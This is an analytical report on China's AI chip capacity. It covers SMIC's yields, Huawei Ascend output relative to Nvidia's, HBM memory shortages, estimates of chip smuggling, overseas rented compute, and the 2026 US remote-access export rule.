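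The research firm SemiAnalysis examined Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor under a microscope to see how far SMIC has taken repeated patterning. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* reports that the metal lines on SMIC's newest process, N+3, are only 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 nanometres on Intel's newest. SMIC probably needs at least four exposures for such a layer, so a machine spends at least four times as long on it. Each exposure must line up with the previous ones and requires extra coating, etching and cleaning, any of which can ruin a die. If repeated patterning adds 300 steps and each leaves 99.9% of dies intact, SMIC loses about a quarter of the dies that would otherwise work.

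SMIC's transistors are less impressive than its wiring. It fits about 113 million of them into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) also finds that the Kirin 9030, a phone processor, is still much less efficient than its foreign competitors.

Yield depends on the size of the die as well as the process. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

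share of dies that work = e^(−*D* × *A*)

Here *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die in square centimetres. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip and assumes that 70% of them work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The Institute for Progress's yield figure of 60% for Nvidia's dies of about 800 square millimetres implies 0.064 for TSMC, about a quarter as many. The table applies both rates to dies of different sizes.

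| Die | Area (square millimetres) | Yield at SMIC's assumed rate | Yield at TSMC's implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 70% | 92% |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | 77% |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% | 65% |
| Nvidia's largest | about 800 | 12% | 60% |

Published yields at both foundries are much lower for AI chips than for the 7 nm process in general, probably in large part because AI chips have larger dies. SMIC has not confirmed any of these figures, and the 70% is an assumption, so the table is better evidence of the pattern than of the exact values.

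Huawei seems to have reached a similar conclusion. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the yields in the table, a wafer would provide dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Each 950 is slower (about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.76), but a wafer of them supplies more than twice as much computing power.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes nearly 1.1 million Ascend 950s, which would take about 3,500 wafers a month at that rate. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better in 2026. Huawei's AI chips would then need only about 6% of that capacity.

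Other analysts think SMIC's capacity is a tighter constraint. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that a shortage of 7 nm capacity holds Chinese designers back more than any lack of design skill. Both views can be right if phone processors take up most of the 7 nm lines. Patel and colleagues note that small phone chips are better business for SMIC than large AI dies because a much larger share of them work. SMIC could presumably switch wafers to AI chips, but it would have to take them from its phone customers.

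### Other Chinese designers

Those 15 companies include Cambricon and Moore Threads, whose sales rose by 108% and 147% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Cambricon's chips are popular with ByteDance. Alibaba and Baidu design their own chips. Hart (2026) reports in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* that Biren's revenue rose nearly twentyfold in the same period, from a very small base to $184 million. Hart also gives a projection that Huawei will have about 60% of the Chinese market by the end of the year.

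Biren also shows that a good chip design is of little use without a factory to make it. Its 2022 chip, the BR100, had a slightly higher 16-bit speed than the H100. Blablová and Rahman point out that buyers could never get it in large numbers, because export controls cut Biren off from TSMC's wafers.

### TSMC dies and Korean memory in earlier Ascends

Huawei had the same problem but had first stockpiled many foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC and shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips used one die, and 653,000 of the 2025 chips used two, so the two years' shipments needed about 2 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC.

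This makes it hard to judge what SMIC had achieved by then. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies in those chips. Patel and colleagues think that SMIC made many of them, but that Huawei lacked the memory to turn them all into finished chips.

The memory came mostly from Samsung. The US announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues expected these stocks to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks some lasted into 2026.

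### Memory from CXMT

Chinese factories cannot yet replace that supply. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, runs three plants that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* finds that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to several Chinese designers and plans limited production by the end of the year. About 20–30% of its HBM3E stacks are usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

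CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. Because ordinary memory is scarce too, it earned a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026. Every wafer it moves to HBM at a 25% yield therefore probably reduces its profit. But Chinese chip designers badly need memory. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers have raised prices by 20–50% as memory costs made it harder to increase output.

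### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Because memory is the scarcest part, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by working out how many chips each source of memory can supply. For the stockpile, it assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, with 16 gigabytes in each, and that 80% of chips survive packaging:

memory Huawei received = 13 million × 16 × 0.8 ≈ 166 million gigabytes

memory used by the end of 2025 = (300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million gigabytes

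chips the rest can supply = (166 − 122) million ÷ 128 × 0.8 ≈ 280,000

The second line covers the 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei made from late 2024 on. Memory smuggled in during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds chips with Chinese HBM, chips with memory smuggled in 2026, and the Ascend 950PR, a version of the 950 with slower memory. The H100e column below is the number of chips multiplied by 0.5 for the 950s and 0.76 for the 910C.

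| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, eked out with smuggled memory | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

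Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips with about 23 million H100e, or 3.9 each:

Huawei ÷ Nvidia = (1.5 ÷ 5.9) × (0.59 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 0.04

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and each has about 15% of the computing power, so their combined computing power is 3.8% as much. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure is at most 6%.

The total of 1.5 million agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations, but the breakdown is less certain. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled amounts from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors, and calls this part highly speculative. It also estimates that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, although Tom's Hardware could not confirm that XMC's line has produced any. Huawei describes the memory in the 950PR as HBM of its own design and does not say who makes it. Epoch AI suspects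 it is closer to phone memory, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor to be HBM.

About two fifths of the computing power in the table depends on foreign memory. Without the chips that use it, Huawei's output would be about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's. Chips with Chinese HBM alone come to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei does slightly better on memory bandwidth. Its chips in the table have as much combined bandwidth as about 1.2 million H100s, or roughly 5% of Nvidia's total. Bandwidth is the better comparison for the stage of inference in which a model writes its answer, though half of Huawei's chips have the slower memory, which suits the earlier stage of reading the prompt.

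### Larger systems and better software

Huawei makes up for weak chips mainly by linking more of them. The CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's system for the same speed, and the chips account for most of that difference. According to Blablová and Rahman, the 910C does about half as many 16-bit operations per joule as Nvidia's B200. The rest of the difference comes from the size of the system. At 700 watts each, the 384 chips draw about 270 of the CloudMatrix's 559 kilowatts, and the optical links, switches, ordinary processors and other equipment use the remaining power.

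Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 of its 950 chips, and the company plans a system with 15,488 chips for late 2027. If the SuperPoD used as much power per chip as Huawei's CloudMatrix, which uses the 910C, it would draw about 12 megawatts. Nvidia's GB200 racks could match its speed with 3.3 megawatts. The gap is probably smaller because the 950 has smaller dies, but Huawei's customers will still need cheap electricity.

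According to Epoch AI, Huawei's CloudMatrix connects every pair of chips with full-speed links, but Huawei cannot do this for 8,192 chips. It instead arranges them in a hierarchy, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a system. Messages between distant chips share links that can become congested, so software has to place each part of a model near the parts it exchanges most data with.

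Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, could suit such a system well. They consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and each word fragment passes through only a few of them. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives each chip less to hold and compute. Huawei says that 96% of the messages in this arrangement are only two bytes long, so the links need to handle very many messages with little data in each. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the gap in practice, but Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to check this.

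McGuire calculated that even on very generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks.

Software can change results as much as hardware. On the same Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Since then, Huawei has published many components of CANN, its programming tools, so that outsiders can fix them. It has also given the Ascend 950 hardware support for the programming model that Nvidia's CUDA uses. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA.

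### The roadmap and stacked logic

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the best chips each company has on general sale, measured at 4-bit precision, which both companies now use for inference.

| Year | Huawei (thousand trillion operations per second) | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950: 2 | B300: 13.5 | 7 times |
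| 2027 | Ascend 950: 2 | Rubin: 35 | 17.5 times |
| 2028 | Ascend 960: 4 | Rubin Ultra: about 38 | 9.5 times |

Nvidia has not settled the design of Rubin Ultra, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 2028 will be between 9-fold and 18-fold. The Ascend 970, due at the end of 2028, would be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024.

Huawei promises a fourfold gain in performance from its 950 chip to its 970. SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20%, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come mainly from larger dies or more dies in each package. China is fairly strong in packaging, since firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign companies for decades, but a larger package contains more parts that can fail.

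In the longer term, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits between two dies bonded face to face with tiny copper connections. This doubles the silicon per square millimetre of the chip's footprint and shortens some of the wires. It doesn't require EUV, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. Huawei first used it in its 2026 Kirin phone chip and reports 54% more transistors per unit of area.

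Huawei also reports a power saving of 41%, measured with the folded chip running at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts and the older one at 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts. The power a processor uses for switching is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage:

(2.5 ÷ 2.75) × (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.61

The lower settings alone would cut power use by about 39%. So if Huawei is right that the two chips perform equally, folding saves power mainly by letting a slower chip do the same work. At full voltage the folded chip can run 13% faster, but it then loses most of the power saving.

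Folding an Ascend AI chip into two stacked dies is much harder than folding a phone chip. An AI chip gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and heat from the inner die has to escape through the other die. A stacked pair also works only if both dies do. If 70% of dies work, about half of all pairs do, but at the 12% yield of an 800-square-millimetre die, only about 1% would. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid much of that loss but slow the process.

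Huawei plans its first folded Ascend chip, the 990, for 2030, and wants to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to stack 1.6 nm logic in 2028, which would give them nearly four times the transistor density of that year's Ascend chips.

### Chinese lithography machines

A Chinese EUV machine would make most of these workarounds unnecessary. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing one but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reported in August that an EUV prototype existed but had made no chips.

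The start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine at a Shanghai trade fair. The company says the source produces more than 15 watts, while ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018. All else being equal, a machine with the weaker source would expose about a seventeenth as many wafers an hour.

The gap between Langdao Silex's EUV light source and ASML's is probably wider than Langdao's claimed 15 watts suggests. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports a suspicion that the company measured the power at the glowing metal droplet, whereas ASML measures it after a mirror has collected the light. Langdao's specifications fit this suspicion. They list a 1,000-watt laser and say that just over 2% of its energy becomes EUV light, which makes about 20 watts at the droplet. If the 15 watts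 were measured after the mirror, that would leave little room for losses on the way. The company kept the source switched off at the fair and expects to need three to five years to produce it commercially. A Chinese EUV machine would also need mirrors and wafer stages that match ASML's.

Progress with older technology matters more for this decade. China has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for 7 nm chips. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) says they are for limited commercial deployment. James puts production at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. Chinese suppliers are much stronger in etching and deposition machines. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* cites a Bernstein Research forecast that Chinese suppliers could take 52% of the country's market for wafer-making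 equipment in 2028, up from 28% in 2026. That would protect SMIC against some new controls, but a factory cannot use more etching machines without more lithography machines.

### Forecasts to 2030

Most forecasts leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, though they differ about how much memory it will have.

| Forecast | Year | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median and very generous cases | 2027 | 1% and 2% |
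| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | about 1% |
| Epoch AI, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | about 11% |
| Epoch AI, rapid growth in Chinese memory | 2030 | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI breaks the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei into the amount of memory each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 to one. By 2028, Epoch AI expects CXMT's expansion to cut the memory ratio to 11, but it expects Nvidia's faster chips to raise the ratio of computing power per gigabyte to 9, which leaves a gap of about 100 to one. More memory therefore helps Huawei less and less unless its processors also improve.

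The smuggling case is an upper limit, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 1% case is probably too low a forecast of Huawei's total output, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which supply more than two fifths of the computing power in 2026. If Huawei made 750,000 such chips in 2028, each as fast as an Ascend 960, they would add about 750,000 H100e to the roughly one million in Epoch AI's forecast, raising Huawei's share to nearly 2%. Huawei's published plans include no such chips, but a memory shortage could lead the company to change them.

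Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about what Chinese factories could do. They calculated that SMIC could make the dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if memory supply were not a limit. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, or 17% of Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia, and most of what China would need for parity with its economy. They also thought that China could easily make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, once CXMT had the equipment. They forecast that CXMT would make 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, but its plants now under construction or in negotiation could take it past 600,000.

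Much of the disagreement is about how quickly CXMT converts its lines to HBM and improves its yields. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028, up from 30,000 two years earlier. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, with all Chinese memory makers expanding rapidly, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e, and Nvidia will presumably have grown since 2028.

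Chinese commentators are more hopeful, but they tend to judge progress by the domestic market. In Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology institute, says the gap with the frontier is "no longer wide". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that this is Huawei's own estimate, given without sales figures. It may well be true, since Nvidia sells so little there. Xu also says Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot meet demand at home.

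## Licensed sales, smuggling and rented data centres

Chinese companies use American-designed chips to make up part of their shortage of domestic ones. They buy some under US licences, get others from smugglers and rent the rest in data centres abroad. The US government has changed its rules on sales several times since 2022 and has prosecuted smugglers, but until November 2026 it left most of the renting unrestricted.

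### Chips designed to fit the rules

BIS, the US bureau that writes the export rules, issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. BIS ended this workaround on 17 October 2023 with much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has unusually fast memory.

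The table groups ChinaTalk's count of sales by the rules in force at the time. The last row is a rough estimate based on Nvidia's revenue.

| Period | Main chips sold to China | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20, AMD MI308X | 1.53 million | 245,000 |
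| August to October 2026 | H200, by licence | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |

Companies legally sold China computing power equal to about 155,000 H100 chips in the year when the A800 and H800 were on sale. Over the next 18 months they sold the equivalent of about 163,000 a year, so the tighter export rule did not reduce legal sales. But sales stopped growing while the rest of the world bought several times as much each year, and China's share of new supply fell.

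Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 a chip. At that price, buyers paid $80,000 for computing power equivalent to one H100, when an H100 cost about $25,000, so they evidently wanted the H20 for its memory.

In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20 as well, which ended sales. The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

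### Many H200 licences, few deliveries

After President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, the January 2026 rule set the conditions. One was that the US government would receive 25% of the revenue, which it collects as a duty. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they have to enter the United States, where the duty is due, before going to China.

According to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia, AMD and their customers sought permission for 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. An H200 counts as one H100e and AMD's MI325X as about 1.3, so the approvals covered at least 879,000 H100e, about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the data, which also show that the department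 treated buyers unevenly. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, report that Tencent got approval for all 150,000 chips it requested, while Alibaba got approval for only 75,000 of about 950,000.

Few of the Nvidia H200 chips licensed for sale to China arrived. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences. ByteDance and Tencent received the first shipments in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run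 them.

Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. At $25,000 a chip, that is 96,000 H200s, roughly a ninth of the number Washington had approved. Beijing's import restrictions therefore seem to have limited H200 sales more than American licensing did.

Sales have since stopped. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that the company no longer shipped licensed chips of the H200's generation to China or included them in its forecasts. She gave no reason and did not say whether the decision was final, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. The halt has little effect on China in the short run, because 100,000 H100e is less than a tenth of what Chinese companies probably make in a year.

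### Estimating what smugglers moved

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates based on different evidence.

The first estimate covers chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which involve about 157,000 chips, equal in computing power to about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that computing power. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company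 that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not all be in China, and few of the allegations on the list have been tested in court.

Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling never came to light. A simplified version of the calculation is:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

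If half of the alleged chips reached China and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or about 560,000 H100e. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000. The detection rate affects the estimate most. The simplified formula gives 1.4 million at a 10% rate and about 180,000 at 80%. Epoch AI chose a median of 25% partly because researchers have found similar rates for tax evasion and somewhat higher ones for corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either.

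The second estimate starts from the black market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and sellers have described deals ranging from a few dozen chips to thousands. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each might sell in a year, then added about a fifth for chips that users import without a dealer. The median result is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

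Other researchers have arrived at lower figures, which Epoch AI converts to a common unit.

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about the type of chip. ChinaTalk assumed that the average chip smuggled in 2025 was worth 1.4 H100s, while Epoch AI assumed 1.7 because recent cases involve more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS, so the estimates' rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. The figure of about a million H100e implied by Nanos and colleagues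 rests mostly on other evidence and falls inside Epoch AI's range.

Trade records provide a check that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. The gap makes sense if smugglers deceive only Malaysian customs officers, since importing the servers is legal in China. If every dollar of the gap bought as much computing power as in the Supermicro case, the servers passing through Malaysia alone would contain about 180,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. But the gap may include ordinary servers, and some of the machines may be ones that prosecutors have already described.

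Smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. In April, Epoch AI thought it might have slowed because US investigators had broken up several large operations and China could again buy some chips legally. It has not ended, however, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia's B300, a chip never licensed for China, was recently found in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

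### Renting in Johor

Renting computing power has long been the easier option for a company that wants to train a model. MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their company leased about 300 Nvidia servers there, trained its model and took the parameters home without bringing any chips into China.

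Most lawyers and officials considered it legal for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The 2023 controls barred sales of these chips to companies headquartered in China, anywhere in the world, but did not clearly forbid a Malaysian company from buying them and renting them out. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, called such rentals perfectly legal, even in data centres inside the United States. It reported that hyperscalers were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years.

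ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Their share rises to a third among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Clusters of this size are large enough to be useful for frontier training. The rented capacity is about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

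About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with probable Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest is at a site that Oracle uses on the Indonesian island of Batam. The Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100e between January and October.

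ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, with good reason. Its estimate of the rented share of China's computing power fell from more than a third in April to a fifth seven months later, but the rented amount barely changed, from about 1.1 million H100e to 1.2 million. The share fell because the new model includes far more computing power from other sources. The new figures imply a total of about 6 million H100e, more than twice the April estimate of 2.8 million. Chinese factories could not have supplied most of that increase in seven months, so the change must come largely from the method.

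The new figure of 1.2 million H100e is also hard to reconcile with the growth in Johor. If the tracked sites added 700,000 H100e this year, Chinese companies rented only about 500,000 at the end of 2025, and the April estimate was about twice too high. It is also uncertain who the tenants are, because researchers usually infer this from company accounts and press reports. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the lower figure described as more likely. The upper figure is what cloud companies could have rented to China after supplying the American laboratories.

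Chinese companies planned to use much more computing power abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would provide nearly as much computing power as China rents in total. BIS returned the applications without a decision. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

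### The remote access rule

On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule on remote access took effect. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

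12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review (2026) also calculates the limit for other chips, which is 333 B200s, 222 B300s or four of Nvidia's GB200 racks. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, 758 H100s draw just over a megawatt, whereas BIS had told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

A company limited to 758 H100s would need about 26 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. But it could complete the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 in about five months, so the limit allows the final training run of a capable late-2024 model, though not necessarily the experiments behind it. The 300 servers in the Malaysian example would hold about three times the limit if they had eight H100s each.

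The limit applies to the combined computing power of all covered customers at a data centre, so ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would exceed it. BIS also adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", separate sites that share work over a network. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, which would be of some use for inference but little use for one large training run.

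Exporters have to know who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator cannot or will not tell the exporter, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that exporters also need a licence when the data centre's tenant is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve covered companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

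BIS made one exception, for data centres that provide computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), such a system may only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and must not generate new content. The exporter has to report the arrangement. The definition would cover TikTok's video feed but not a chatbot.

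The rule also requires new licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. The exemption for buyers with American headquarters does not cover the limit on serving Chinese customers, so an American cloud company in Johor still cannot rent more than 758 H100s to ByteDance without permission. Holland & Knight adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for deals among companies that Washington has already approved.

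Another part of the rule makes it harder for foreign foundries to produce AI chips for Chinese designers. Foundries could previously certify for themselves that a chip was not meant for data centres. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung have paused shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi while they work out which chips need a licence.

BIS used the same rule to repeal the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide, with limits that depended on a country's tier, though each customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the repeal changes little in practice, but it ends the prospect of a ceiling on how many American chips most countries may buy. The United States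 now restricts particular destinations and users instead.

### The dispute over authority

BIS has authority over exports of goods, software and technology, and renting out a computer exports none of these to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity is a service outside the export rules. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January by a large majority, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but it has not become law.

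The new rule gets around this by regulating the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a shipment will go to a data centre with large Chinese tenants. This part of the rule is probably the easiest to defend, because BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. For chips already in place, BIS treats a change of use as a transfer within the country. A Malaysian operator that takes on a Chinese tenant would then need American permission even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift.

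The 2023 controls covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this always included cases where a Chinese company rents more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. For three years, lawyers, cloud companies and many officials had acted on the opposite reading, and BIS did little to correct them.

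Companies may comply without testing the argument in court, because a data centre that loses its licence also loses its supply of new chips. Earlier in November, before BIS published the rule, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, almost the same threshold as BIS's 50% test.

### Doubts about enforcement

According to a BIS (2026) press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS will review applications case by case and has not published the factors it will consider, so a permissive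 official could approve many of them without breaking the rule.

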